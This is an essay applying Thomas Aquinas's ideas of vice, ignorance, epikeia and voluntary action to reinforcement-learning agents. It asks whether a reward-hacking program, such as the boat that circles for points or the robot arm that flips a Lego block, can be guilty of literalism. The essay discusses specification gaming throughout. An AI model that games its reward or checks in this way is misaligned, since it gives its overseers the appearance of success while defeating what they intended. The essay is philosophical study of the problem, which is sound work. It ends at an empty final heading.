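# Can a machine that does not understand purposes be guilty of literalism? Aquinas and the reward-optimizing boat

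## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Every rule has a letter, which is what its words require, and a purpose, which is the good it was made to achieve. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, a person who follows the letter can ruin what the rule exists to protect. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that following the letter in such cases was a vice. He gave this vice no name of its own, so this report calls it "literalism".

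Programs that learn to maximise a score often do something that looks like literalism. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, a program that learned to drive a boat in circles for points instead of finishing the race. The program seems to obey the letter and defeat the purpose, but as far as anyone can tell, it had no idea that there was a race or that the points were for anything. Can it still be guilty of literalism? If it can't, is anyone guilty? The answers depend on how such a program comes to act as it does, and on what Aquinas meant by vice, failure and blame.

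### How a program learns from a score

The boat's program learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is just a number. As Sutton and Barto explain in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), nobody tells the learner, or "agent", what to do. At each step it receives an observation, some representation of the state of its surroundings, and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

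The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, defines a policy as roughly a mapping from the situations the agent perceives to the actions it takes in them. A policy can be a simple lookup table, or it can involve a great deal of computation. Training changes the policy. If an action brings a low reward, the learning procedure may alter the policy so that it selects a different action in that situation next time. After enough rounds, the policy tends to select the actions that have brought the most reward.

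One of the textbook's examples, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its learning component observes only whether the battery is high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. It earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 points if it runs flat and has to be rescued. The learning component can use these points to work out when a search is worth the risk, without any notion that cans are litter or that people mind rescuing the robot.

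The quantity that the agent's choices should make as large as possible, on average, is the total reward still to come. In the simplest case this is a plain sum,

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T,

where R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and T is the last step. A sum keeps no record of where its terms came from. Ten points for ten steps of progress and ten points for one trick repeated ten times come to the same thing.

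Sutton and Barto go further and propose the reward hypothesis, which is that all we mean by "goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a number. If the hypothesis holds, the letter and the purpose that Aquinas distinguishes cannot differ inside the formalism, because the reward is the purpose. The only gap left is between the reward function, which is the rule that assigns the numbers, and what its author intended.

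They know about that gap. A chess program, they advise, should get its reward for winning and for nothing else, since a program that earned reward for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even at the cost of the game. They also describe the reward signal as a way of communicating to the agent what one wants done. "Communicating" is a generous word for it. What arrives is one number per step, and those numbers can change a policy without the agent having any representation of the rule that produced them, let alone of the reason for the rule. (Some agents do have a good deal of information about how their rewards come about, as the same chapter points out, so this varies from system to system.)

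Often nobody can measure what a designer wants, so the designer rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. OpenAI says designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because it is hard or infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a textbook treatment of the boat, describes the game's score as a proxy for winning.

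Researchers speak of specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a learner does well by the proxy and badly by the aim behind it. *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), gives the usual definition, which is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its authors had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face whenever the arm was not touching the block. Picking up the block and stacking it is fairly hard, and the arm instead flipped it upside down, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

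The definition covers only behaviour, not what the agent knows. Krakovna and colleagues also apply it to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers. The student presumably knows what homework is for, while the robot arm presumably does not. That difference may not matter much to an engineer repairing a reward function, but it is almost all that matters to someone asking about guilt.

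Whether the flipped block counts as a mistake also depends on who is looking. Krakovna and colleagues write that specification gaming is a good sign to someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. It is a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked, and they trace that problem to the specification rather than to any flaw in the algorithm. They put the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move with which the Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts in its match against Lee Sedol, and they admit to having no objective way to separate the two kinds of surprise. Both came from the same sort of search, but Move 37 was welcome because its specification matched what people wanted, and the flipped block was not because its specification didn't.

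### Vice, and a vicious act

Aquinas (1225–1274) was an Italian Dominican friar who based much of his ethics on Aristotle's. His account of vice is in the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*. The work is divided into questions, and each question into articles that contain objections, an answer and replies.

Aquinas starts from habit, by which he means a stable disposition to act well or badly that is hard to change. *Treatise on Habits*, a set of notes on these questions hosted by the University of Notre Dame, classes virtues, vices and arts as habits, and health and sickness, which come and go more easily, as mere dispositions. Only something that could develop in more than one way has any use for a habit. Fire has none, because its nature fixes a single operation, heating.

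A person with a habit is also free not to use it, as a skilled pianist can choose not to play. In *Of The Subject Of Habits*, Aquinas cites the definition of a habit as "that whereby we act when we will", which he takes from the Muslim philosopher Averroes, whom he calls "the Commentator".

A vice, strictly speaking, is a bad habit of a rational agent. Human beings are the kind of thing they are because they have reason, Aquinas argues in *Of Vice And Sin Considered In Themselves*, so a human vice is a disposition that runs against the order of reason. (He also has a wider sense of the word, which takes in things without reason and needs separate treatment.)

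A vicious act is different from a vice, and either can occur without the other. A habit doesn't compel anyone to act on it, so an honest woman can tell a lie, and one lie neither gives her the vice of lying nor destroys the honesty she has acquired. Likewise, a man can have a vice and not act on it on a given day. Aquinas holds that the act is worse than the vice, against the objection that a vice lasts longer and gives rise to many bad acts. He argues that people call a habit bad only because of the acts it leads to, and that it is just to punish a man for a vicious act but not for a vicious habit that has led to none. In *On Evil*, a separate set of disputed questions, he says that no one incurs demerit for habits. Someone so weak that he would give in to any temptation has done nothing to answer for if no temptation reaches him.

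The question "Is the machine guilty of literalism?" combines two questions that can have different answers. One is whether the machine is to blame for an act, and the other is about its standing disposition. A trained policy can be compared to a habit because repetition produces it, it persists, and it shows in one action after another. But even a close resemblance would not settle whether the machine is to blame.

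### Evil, failure and blame

The most useful part of Aquinas for understanding the boat's case is a short pair of articles in the question *Of The Consequences Of Human Actions*. There he orders evil, failure and blame from the widest idea to the narrowest. Everything blameworthy is a failure, and every failure is an evil, but some evils are not failures and some failures are not blameworthy.

"Failure" here translates *peccatum*, which older English versions render as "sin", a word that misleads modern readers. Aquinas, following Aristotle, says that a grammarian commits a *peccatum* when he writes badly, and a doctor when he gives the wrong medicine, though neither need be wicked. First Things' *Does God cause sin?*, which summarizes a related passage in *On Evil*, suggests the Greek *hamartia*, "missing the mark", as background to the term.

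Evil is the widest of the three because it includes any privation of good, in any subject. A privation is the lack of something that ought to be there. Aquinas remarks that it is not an evil for a human being to have no wings or for a stone to be blind. A lame leg is an evil because legs ought to bear weight, but the lameness is not a failure, because a leg is not an act.

A failure is an act that is done for an end but is not ordered to that end as it should be. The limp caused by a lame leg is a failure, because walking has an end and limping falls short of it. A grammarian's slip is a failure for the same reason. Nobody thinks worse of the lame man for limping. Aquinas allows that the grammarian may get a poor reputation as a grammarian, but that is a judgment of his skill, since a man can be bad at grammar and still be a decent person.

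Blame also requires that the agent had power over the act. In *Whether a human action deserves praise or blame*, Aquinas says that to blame someone is to impute the badness of an act to him, and that this holds only if the act was in his power, so that he had dominion over it. Human beings have that dominion through the will. An ordinary thief is to blame because the taking is an evil, it departs from what reason requires, and he could have chosen not to do it. Aquinas adds that evil, failure and guilt are the same thing in voluntary acts like this one, but they can differ in acts that are not voluntary.

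The thief was not bound to take the money, even if it tempted him. *On Evil* argues, using adultery as its example, that the will can acquiesce or not, however strongly a pleasure attracts it. If pleasure moved the will as necessarily as natural causes act on matter, human wrongdoing would be exactly like failure in nature. This raises the question of whether reward alters a policy with that same necessity.

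Aquinas distinguishes the last end of an act from its proximate end, the nearer thing it brings about. When nature fails, as in a malformed birth, it forms something but misses the last end, which is the perfection of the creature. The will fails in the same way when an adulterer gets his pleasure but misses happiness. An act can therefore achieve its proximate end and still fail. This applies to specification gaming too, so the robot arm's full reward for an upside-down block does not show that nothing went wrong.

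The other detail is that an act fails by departing from its *due* order to an end, and Aquinas says that some rule measures what is due. For things that act by nature, the rule is the natural force that inclines them to their end. For things done by will, it is human reason and, above that, the eternal law, which is God's ordering of things. A trained program fits neither description neatly. The arm that flipped the block did not fail if the measure is the program's own inclination, but it did fail if the measure is its makers' reason. Krakovna and colleagues found the same split between the tester of algorithms and the person who wants the blocks stacked, and Aquinas's two articles do not resolve it.

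### Five conditions for guilt

Aquinas never lists the conditions an agent must meet to be guilty of literalism. The list below combines points from several of his texts, and he might have divided the conditions differently.

1. Someone has addressed a rule to the agent. In *On Evil* a carpenter makes a crooked cut because he goes ahead without his ruler. His fault is not that he sometimes puts the ruler down; it is that he cuts without it when he ought to use it. That presupposes a ruler meant for him.

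2. The agent knows the rule's purpose, and can see that the letter defeats it in the case at hand. Behind this stands a distinction in Aquinas's account of voluntary action, which *Treatise on Action*, another set of the Notre Dame notes, sets out. An animal apprehends and desires the thing that is in fact its end, but does not grasp it *as* an end or fit means to it. That is imperfect voluntariness. Perfect voluntariness, which belongs to rational beings, requires both. Ignorance does not always excuse, however: an agent who ought to have known the purpose may still answer for the act.

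3. The agent has control over the act, in the sense that it could have refrained. Without this there can be failure, but there is nothing to impute.

4. The agent acts from a settled habit. A single blameworthy act needs no habit behind it, so the charge of a vicious act can succeed where this condition fails. The charge of having a vice cannot.

5. The act does defeat the purpose. Keeping to the letter is usually harmless and often a duty, and an agent that does so where letter and purpose agree has not failed at anything.

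## The sword owed to a madman: literalism in someone who can understand

A man leaves his sword with someone for safekeeping, then goes mad and, in a frenzy, demands it back. The law requires anyone holding a deposit to return it when the owner asks, so under a literal reading the holder must give him the sword.

Aquinas discusses this case in *Epieikeia*, a question in the second part of the *Summa*, and he thinks it would be bad to return the sword. Lawmakers require people to return deposits because that is just in most cases, and they want the law to serve justice and the common good. Arming a man in a frenzy serves neither. Aquinas also mentions an owner who wants his deposit back so that he can fight against his own country. In both cases, returning the property does harm that no lawmaker wanted from a law about deposits. The second owner may be sane, so the objection to returning the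 sword can't rest only on the idea that a madman has lost his claim to it.

To act well here, the keeper needs the virtue of *epikeia*, or equity. A person with this virtue sets aside the letter of the law and does what justice and the common good require, which here means keeping the sword. Aquinas does not discuss what happens when the owner recovers, but presumably the owner gets the sword back, since it is still his.

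The keeper can refuse to return the sword without judging the law of deposits. This matters because Aquinas quotes Augustine as objecting that people may judge a law while they are making it, but afterwards a judge may only judge by it. Aquinas answers that judging a law means saying that it was a bad law to make. The keeper can think the law excellent and still see that he should not follow its letter in this case.

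Another objection is that equity undermines strictness, which is also supposed to be a virtue. Aquinas replies that strictness means following the law in the cases where one should follow it, so it never conflicts with equity. He adds that it is "vicious to follow the letter of the law" where one should not. This remark, only half a sentence long, is the basis for calling literalism vicious.

He supports it with a line of Roman law, which he cites from a codex "of laws and constitutions". (The contents list of *The Civil Law*, an English translation, includes a title with nearly that name in the first book of Justinian's Code.) The line says that someone who embraces the letter of a law but acts against its intention has acted against the law. On the Roman view, then, the literalist has broken the law he claims to be keeping, so he cannot defend himself as a law-abiding man who went a little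 too far.

The older English translation, online as New Advent's *"Epikeia" or equity*, has "sinful" instead of "vicious", and in the Roman line it describes the offender as someone who "strives to defeat" the lawgiver's intention. If literalism required striving, only a person who meant to frustrate the law could be guilty of it, which would excuse careless people and any machine without intentions. But Aquinas's own remark includes no such requirement, and he uses the Roman line only to support that remark. In his account of ignorance, he also blames people who were not striving for anything. The broader reading, which does not require striving, therefore seems better. In either translation, he is condemning an act, not a settled vice.

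The example was already in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates puts it to Cephalus, an old man who has been praising wealth because it helps people pay their debts. If a friend hands over weapons while sane, then goes mad and asks for them back, should one return them? Cephalus agrees that one should not, so Socrates concludes that justice cannot simply be telling the truth and giving back what one has received. Paul Shorey, the translator, notes that banks were rare in antiquity and that returning a deposit was the standard example of just conduct. The Roman statesman Cicero later also argued that returning a deposit can become contrary to duty.

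Plato uses the case to refute a definition, while Aquinas keeps the law of deposits and asks what sort of person can live under it well. They still share one thought. Socrates grants that the weapons are still due to the madman "in a sense", and Aquinas says that equity departs from what is legally just but not from what is just without qualification.

### The city gates, and the limit on departing from the letter

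In his earlier treatment of human law, Aquinas imagines a city under siege where the law says that the gates must stay shut. The enemy is chasing some citizens who are important to the city's defence and who will die if nobody lets them in. Aquinas says that the guards should open the gates. He argues that a law gets its force from serving the common welfare, and that where it fails to do that it has no power to bind. On this view, the law does not bind the guard at that moment, so opening the gates is not a breach that he has to justify.

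Anyone who finds a law inconvenient could easily use this as an excuse, and Aquinas limits it. If keeping to the letter brings no sudden danger, ordinary people may not decide for themselves what is good for the city. They must go to the ruler, who has the authority to grant exceptions. If the danger is sudden and there is no time to ask, the necessity itself supplies the exception. Someone who doubts whether the lawmaker would want an exception should either follow the letter or consult those in charge. Aquinas makes a similar division when he discusses *epieikeia*. Doubtful cases call for a ruler's interpretation, while in obvious ones one only has to carry the law out.

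These two passages don't fit together perfectly. Suppose the sword's owner calmly tells the keeper that he will collect it next week and kill his neighbour with it. The harm is obvious, but there is plenty of time to consult the authorities. According to the passage about the siege, the keeper should go to them, while the one about equity suggests that he can simply refuse. In practice he can do both, because keeping the sword for a few more days does little harm.

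More importantly, the rule for doubtful cases means that following the letter with a bad result is not enough for guilt. A guard at dusk might see riders coming and be unable to tell whether they are his own captains or enemies in captured cloaks. If he keeps the gates shut and the riders turn out to be his captains, who die outside the wall, he has followed the letter and the result has defeated the law's purpose. But he has done what Aquinas tells people in doubt to do. Guilt also depends on how clear the case was to the person who had to decide.

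So doubtful cases are poor evidence of literalism. At dusk, a prudent guard and a guard who would never open the gates both keep them shut. They behave differently only when the case is obvious, with the captains in plain view and the enemy behind them.

### Four keepers of the sword

In discussing equity, Aquinas assumes that the keeper can see the owner's state. He deals with ignorance elsewhere, mainly in two questions of *The Summa Theologica* (1947 English edition), one on voluntary action and one on the causes of sin. He does not return to the sword there, so the verdicts below apply his account of ignorance to a case he did not address.

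*The Summa Theologica* (1947) explains, in its question on the causes of sin, how ignorance can lead to a bad act. Deciding what to do takes both general and particular knowledge. A man holds back from killing his father because he knows that one must not kill one's father and that this man is his father. If he lacks either piece of knowledge, he may kill him. The keeper likewise needs to know that one should not arm a frenzied man and that the man at the door is frenzied.

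A keeper who knows both might see the frenzy, hand over the sword, and say that the law left him no choice. He cannot plead ignorance, and the law did leave him a choice, so he is fully to blame. Fear that people would call him a thief if he refused would not clear him either, because Aquinas holds that acts done out of fear are voluntary. The frightened man would rather not act, but he wills the act to avoid something he fears more.

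Now suppose the keeper hears shouting in the street, guesses what it might mean, and sends the sword out with a servant so that he will not have to look. He can truthfully say he did not know the owner was mad, but that does not excuse him. Aquinas calls this affected ignorance, ignorance that a person wants, either as an excuse or so that nothing will hold him back. Aquinas says it even seems to make the act more voluntary and worse, since a man must be very set on doing wrong to put up with ignorance for the sake of it.

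This keeper may not be worse than the one who looked. If he had to avoid looking, perhaps he could not have returned the sword while looking the owner in the face, and that is to his credit. Aquinas leaves some room for this view, since he allows that affected ignorance makes an act involuntary in one respect, because the person would not have done it if he had known. But the keeper chose his ignorance, so he is still guilty, whatever the degree.

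A careless keeper is counting money when the owner arrives, and passes the sword across the table without looking up. He did not want to be ignorant, but he could and should have noticed the owner's madness. Aquinas treats this ignorance as indirectly voluntary and says that it lessens the fault without removing it. Someone who does not recognise an act as wrong does not directly will the wrong, so he acts with less contempt. For the same reason, Aquinas thinks murder is worse when a sober man commits it than when a drunk man does, even though the drunk man is also at fault for drinking.

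Whether the careless keeper should have noticed the owner's madness depends on what he had a duty to know. According to Aquinas, everyone must know the general principles of right, and each person must also know what belongs to his own position. Nobody has a general duty to know theorems of geometry, or particular facts that could have been otherwise, though a given situation can create such a duty. The owner's state of mind is one of these particular facts. The keeper ordinarily has no duty to know it, but he does when he is about to give the owner a weapon. If he were returning a blanket, he probably would not be at fault for failing to notice.

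Aquinas also holds that a person who lacks knowledge he ought to have sins only when it is time to get that knowledge, not at every moment of his life. For the careless keeper, that time is the minute or so when the owner is standing in front of him.

The last keeper looks the owner over and asks a question or two before returning the sword. The owner is calm, makes sense, and gives an ordinary reason for wanting it. An hour later he attacks someone, having hidden his madness from the keeper. Aquinas gives a close parallel, in which an archer takes proper precautions but kills someone he had no way of knowing was coming along the road. The archer's ignorance is not voluntary, and he would not have shot without it, so the killing is involuntary without qualification and he is not to blame. Aquinas calls ignorance that no effort could overcome invincible, and it excuses altogether. The keeper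 also took proper care, so the attack cannot be imputed to him, even though he helped to cause it.

The condition for blame is therefore that the agent knew that following the letter defeated the purpose, or could and should have known it. Both "could" and "should" are necessary. The last keeper had a duty to look but could not have found out by looking. Another keeper could have discovered the madness by hiring a physician to examine everyone who collected a deposit, but no one would say he had a duty to go that far.

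Suppose the last keeper could not have known that the owner was mad, but would have handed over the sword even if someone had told him. Aquinas's example is a man who wants to kill his enemy and shoots him by accident, thinking he is shooting at a stag. The man's ignorance made no difference to what he did, so it does not make the act involuntary, and Aquinas says that such ignorance does not excuse. But he also says that nobody can actually will what he does not know about. That seems to leave only the man's readiness to kill to blame, and Aquinas says elsewhere that no one incurs demerit for a disposition alone. He may have an answer to this, but he does not give it in these two questions.

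### "Could have known" when there is no capacity to know

All of these keepers are human beings who can understand what a law is for. That makes even the keeper whom the madman fooled importantly different from a system that cannot understand any purpose, although neither could have known better.

Aquinas distinguishes ignorance from nescience, the mere absence of knowledge. Ignorance is a privation, the lack of knowledge that one has a natural aptitude to possess. Nescience is not a defect, and Aquinas mentions that Dionysius, an earlier Christian writer, attributed it even to angels. The keeper whom the madman fooled was ignorant, but if nothing in the robot arm that flipped a Lego block upside down could represent what stacking is for, the arm was merely nescient.

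We can clarify what "could have known" means by keeping the agent the same and changing the circumstances. The keeper would have noticed if the owner had shouted or if his story had not made sense, which is what people mean when they say that he could have known on another day but not on this one. No change in circumstances has this effect on the arm. Even with better lighting on the blocks or a thousand more trials, it would not find out what anyone wants the blocks for unless the arm itself were changed.

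It is misleading to say that the arm could not have known, because this suggests that it tried and failed. The phrase "could have known" assumes a capacity that the agent might have used better, and the arm has no such capacity. It also makes no sense to ask whether the arm *should* have known, because Aquinas does not hold people to a duty to know what they are unable to know.

Aquinas excuses invincible ignorance, which is ignorance that study cannot overcome, and study is something a person can take up for himself. The careless keeper could have raised his head. More training might have given the arm the capacity to represent purposes, but the arm does not choose its own training. If its engineers later rebuild it with that capacity, it does not follow that the old arm was negligent.

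Aquinas says that ignorance excuses a person entirely when it shuts out the use of reason entirely, as in madmen. He also says that what people without the use of reason do is, properly speaking, neither voluntary nor involuntary. So if the madman kills someone with his sword, he is not to blame, though a keeper who knowingly gave it to him may be. The madman and the arm both escape blame, but only the madman's condition is a misfortune, because he has lost something a human being ought to have, while the arm has lost nothing.

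A person who does not know what a law is for lacks general knowledge, and Aquinas usually puts that down to negligence. He is much readier to forgive someone who missed a particular fact, such as that a traveller was on the road. Oddly, then, a machine that does not know what its rule is for lacks the kind of knowledge whose absence he forgives least in people. But he is strict with people because he thinks they are all able to acquire this knowledge, and that reason does not apply to the machine.

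Ignorance does not excuse a keeper who would not have cared had he known, because his will was already inclined towards the act. A program that learns only from a score may seem to resemble him, since information about the purpose of the task would change its behaviour only if it helped the program earn more reward. But the program has no will that could have inclined the other way, so it has nothing that needs excusing. This argument assumes that the system has no knowledge of ends at all, and Aquinas does not assume that even about animals.

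## The hound, the arrow and the clock: acting for an end without knowing it as an end

When a sheep runs from a wolf, it is trying to get away. It can do this without any idea of what safety is, but its running is still quite different from a stone rolling down the same hill. Aquinas thinks the sheep runs voluntarily, in a limited sense, but can't be praised or blamed for running. A machine that pursues a score without understanding it might be like the sheep or like the stone.

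### An inner source and some knowledge of the end

In two consecutive articles of the *Summa*, hosted online by the Christian Classics Ethereal Library (CCEL), Aquinas explains what makes an act voluntary. *Whether there is anything voluntary in human acts* starts with a stone. When someone throws it upwards, the source of its movement is outside it, but when it falls, the source is inside it, since in medieval physics heavy things go down by their own nature. The falling stone still does not move itself, because it knows nothing of the end it heads for, and something else must have "imprinted" its direction on it. A thing moves itself, and so moves voluntarily, only if it has both an inner source of movement and some knowledge of the end.

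Aquinas holds that an act can be voluntary even if its inner source is not its first source. Something outside the agent can cause the inner source or set it going. He says this in reply to the objection that nothing ever starts moving purely from within. In his example, a lion sets off because a stag has come into view. He even counts God as such an outside cause, who in his view moves the human will without making its acts any less voluntary.

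This reply matters for machines because it answers the quickest argument that they do nothing of their own accord, which is that their programmers put everything into them. For Aquinas, that alone would not rule out a machine's acting of its own accord. It would depend on whether the programmers put in any knowledge of an end.

In CCEL's *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals*, Aquinas says that knowledge of an end can be perfect or imperfect, and that voluntariness is perfect or imperfect accordingly. Animals have only the imperfect grade, since they are aware of what they seek but do not understand it as an end.

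The understanding that animals lack makes it possible to hold back. Someone who sees a thing as an end, and an action as a way of getting it, can deliberate about both and then act or not. An animal is aware of the thing but moves towards it at once, without deliberating. Aquinas uses this difference to answer the objection that animals do not act voluntarily, since voluntary acts earn praise or blame and animals deserve neither. He agrees that animals deserve neither, but says that praise and blame follow only from perfect voluntariness.

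So two of the conditions for guilt, knowing what the rule is for and being able to refrain, are more closely connected than they looked. If Aquinas is right, an agent that can't know any end as an end also can't refrain in the sense that matters for blame.

Animals get their imperfect knowledge from the senses and from what Aquinas calls the estimative power. First Things' *Interior Senses* quotes his reason for positing this power. A sheep runs from a wolf because the wolf is a natural enemy, not because it dislikes the wolf's colour or shape, and the eye cannot see that something is an enemy. Likewise, a bird gathers straws because they are useful for a nest, though there is nothing pleasant about straw. Some power other than the outer senses must register that a thing is harmful or useful. Perler's *Why is the Sheep afraid of the Wolf* traces the example of the sheep and the wolf to the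 Persian philosopher Avicenna, whose work on the soul strongly influenced later Latin writers.

The bird is an awkward example for Aquinas. If it gathers straw because straw is useful for a nest, it seems to grasp how a means relates to an end, which he says animals can't do. He probably has to say that the bird registers the straw as something to pick up, and that the nest explains this without being the bird's reason. Daniel De Haan defends a view of this kind in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* (2019). He attributes what animals learn by conditioning (associating actions with rewards and punishments) to the estimative power, and says that it attunes them to which activities go with which results, though they don't understand why one leads to the other. A program that learns from a score could fairly be described the same way.

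### The hound at the crossroads

A hound chasing a stag comes to a place where the stag could have taken any of three roads. The hound sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent on either, and takes the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the stag took one of the three roads, that it did not take the first two, and that it must therefore have taken the third.

Aquinas includes this story among the objections in CCEL's *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*. It was already very old. As Oelze explains in *Animal Rationality* (2018), the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus told it to illustrate a form of argument, and he had no wish to credit dogs with reason. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus later used it against the Stoics as proof that dogs do reason. (A real dog might well sniff at the last road too, but most of the writers who discussed the case accepted the story.)

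Aquinas says that the hound does not choose its road. Choice means taking one thing in preference to another, so it requires an appetite that could go to either. The human will is naturally fixed on the good in general but can pursue different particular goods, while an animal's appetite is naturally fixed on particular things. He says that a sheep eats one grass and leaves another without choosing, just as fire goes up instead of down without choosing.

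Aquinas explains the hound's apparent logic by comparing the hound to an arrow and a clock. An arrow flies straight at the target as though it had reason, but the reason directing it is the archer's. Clocks and all the other machines people build show the same kind of order. For Aquinas, natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art, so the good sense in the hound's behaviour belongs to God, who gave hounds their inclinations.

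Oelze compares Aquinas's hound to a computer that solves hard problems because a rational person programmed it. He adds that Aquinas distinguishes animals from arrows, since an animal perceives things through its own organs and reacts to what it perceives. The hound acts on what it smells, or fails to smell, without God pushing it down the road.

De Haan has a point when he calls Aquinas's reply "far too indeterminate to be adequate", because "God gave it a natural inclination" would explain any clever behaviour equally well. He also thinks it misleading for Aquinas to say that nature fixes an animal's appetite on one particular thing, and suggests saying instead that animals can pursue a limited variety of goods in their surroundings. A wolf has to pick out likely prey and then hunt it with its pack, which involves much more than bolting at the sight of something.

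Oelze also describes a harder case than the hound, from Aquinas's contemporary Roger Bacon. Bacon said he once watched a cat trying to catch fish in a large stone tank. The fish kept escaping its claws, so it pulled out the stopper, waited for the water to drain, and took the fish from the dry bottom. Bacon did not think the cat had reasoned either. He said that by instinct and "natural industry" it brought many things together for the sake of one, much as a person brings premises together for a conclusion. But it is a stretch to suppose that cats are born with an inclination to pull out stoppers.

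Trained machines create a similar difficulty for the arrow comparison. The robot arm that flipped its Lego block upside down also did something clever that none of its designers had thought of. The designers did choose the reward function, so in one respect the arm was like an arrow that flew exactly where the archer aimed it, at a target hung in the wrong place. But an archer also chooses the arrow's path, and nobody chose the flip, which came from trial and error. Aquinas could reply that the designers' reason shows in the search method, much as a clockmaker's shows in a clock that strikes at an hour he never tested. That seems fair, but it means the behaviour shows much less of the maker's mind than an arrow's flight does.

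### Training an animal

People can also train animals to do things they don't do by nature. In CCEL's *Whether there can be any habits in the powers of the sensitive*, Aquinas answers the objection that animals cannot have habits because they have no will. He says that animals left to themselves act from instinct and have no habits of action, but that human reason can accustom them to behave in certain ways, and to that extent we can admit habits in them. He quotes Augustine's remark that fear of pain keeps wild beasts from their keenest pleasures, and that people call the beasts tame once this has become customary.

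But he then says that an animal's habit is incomplete because the animal cannot choose whether to use it, so properly speaking it is not a habit. A dog that has learned to sit at a whistle does not consider, as a pianist can, whether to use its training.

Trained animals may seem to be counterexamples to this. De Haan points out that they disobey as well as obey, and that people reasonably hold them to account for misbehaving, though not as responsible agents in the strict sense. In *De veritate*, his disputed questions on truth, Aquinas allows animals "a sort of conditional freedom", because they can do a thing or not do it depending on how they judge, but he denies that they control how they judge. A dog that leaves the meat alone while its owner is in the room, and eats it once the owner has gone, is judging two different situations as its nature and memory lead it to, rather than weighing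 its training and deciding against it.

The same article discusses rewards and punishments in a way that closely resembles reinforcement learning. An objector argues that animals must have free choice because people can coax them with favours and frighten them with threats. Aquinas replies that favours and beatings affect people differently. A person can accept or refuse an offer by a judgment of reason. An animal remembers earlier favours and beatings, and so comes to perceive one thing as friendly and another as hostile. After a beating, it obeys its trainer out of fear. Aquinas says this requires only that the animal's actions, considered by themselves, could go either way, not that the animal is free.

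This helps with a question left over from his account of blame, whether reward changes a policy with the same necessity as natural causes act on matter. It seems to, and more directly than a beating changes a dog. The beating works through the dog's perception, because the dog has to remember it and feel afraid. In many learning systems the policy never perceives the reward, and the learning procedure just uses it to adjust the policy. A worker can accept a bonus and still think the job is a waste of time, but a policy can't stay the same after a reward unless the learning procedure itself makes no change.

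Training also starts from a different place in each case. Augustine's beasts had strong desires before anyone tamed them, and the fear of pain had to overcome those desires. A policy usually begins with arbitrary settings and no particular inclination, so training supplies whatever inclination it ends up with.

### The case against voluntary machines, and what survives of it

Alejo Sison and Dulce Redín argue that machines cannot act voluntarily. Their paper, *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents* (2021), joins a debate about whether to build machines that would make ethical judgments without a person guiding them at the time. They define voluntary action much as Aquinas does, as action that starts in the agent and is done with knowledge of its purpose and the means to it.

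They think that machines fail on both counts. A machine's power supply, instructions and goal all come from outside, and it can only work out efficient means to that goal. It has no will and understands nothing, so it can't justify what it does. They conclude that its operations are closer to involuntary ones, because the algorithm forces them and they take place in ignorance. They also use Aristotle's distinction between production, which makes some external thing, and action, which people do for its own sake. A chair can be good whether a person or a machine made it. But giving money away is generous only if the giver does it for the right reason, and a machine has nothing of that kind to judge.

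Their argument from outside origins is weaker than it looks. Aquinas allows the inner source of a voluntary act to have an outside cause, and he could hardly deny this, since no one makes his own will. Their point about goals also separates machines from people less sharply than they suggest. If nature fixes the will on the good in general, people did not choose their last end either. But people can take up and drop particular ends, which the can-collecting robot cannot do.

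"Forced" is also the wrong word. Sison and Redín themselves quote Aristotle's account of a forced act as one to which the agent contributes nothing. A policy does contribute something, because the same robot with a different policy will respond differently to the same observations. No one wrote the policy out as a list of instructions, either, since training produced it. Aquinas would call the machine's lack of knowledge nescience rather than ignorance, because a machine was never the sort of thing that could know.

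Their claim that a machine does not understand its purpose survives all this, and it is enough to rule out perfect voluntariness. It leaves open whether a policy might have the imperfect kind that Aquinas finds in animals. (They do use the phrase "imperfectly voluntary", but they mean such things as a person writing a note during an unrelated phone call.)

There is some reason to put a policy on the animals' level. Suppose a robot's policy steers it towards a can, and when someone moves the can, the robot changes course towards its new position. The policy then has an inner source of motion, and something in it tracks where the can is. An arrow has nothing like this, since it will fly to where the target was. Some learning methods also train an estimate of how much reward is likely to follow from a given situation. This estimate works rather like the estimative power, because it marks a situation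 as good or bad, which colours and shapes alone do not.

The comparison also fails in other ways. According to Aquinas Online's *Estimative Sense*, the estimative power exists for the animal's good and need not rest on earlier experience, so a lamb avoids a wolf without having to learn to. A policy's valuations normally all come from training, but this is the smaller difference, since animals learn too. The larger difference is that these valuations need not serve the machine's good at all. The can-collecting robot loses three points when its battery runs flat, which looks a little like self-preservation, but its designers could just as easily have given it three points for running flat, and it would have learned to do that instead.

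It is also unclear what end the policy would apprehend. If the end is the score, most policies do not apprehend it. Engineers can switch off the reward after training, and the policy will still select the same actions. If the end is the can, a policy that tracks cans more plausibly apprehends it. But the can-collecting robot's policy could be a table with one row for a high battery and another for a low one, and it is hard to see what in such a table could apprehend anything.

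Trained policies therefore belong in different places on Aquinas's scale. A policy that is just a two-row table belongs with the clock, which runs by an inner mechanism in a direction someone else gave it. A policy that tracks an object is closer to the trained animal, if tracking something counts as apprehending it. Aquinas would probably have said it does not, because he thought this kind of apprehension belongs to a living body with senses and desires. But even if he was wrong, such a policy could have at most imperfect voluntariness, which does not warrant praise or blame.

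### Do all things of one nature act alike?

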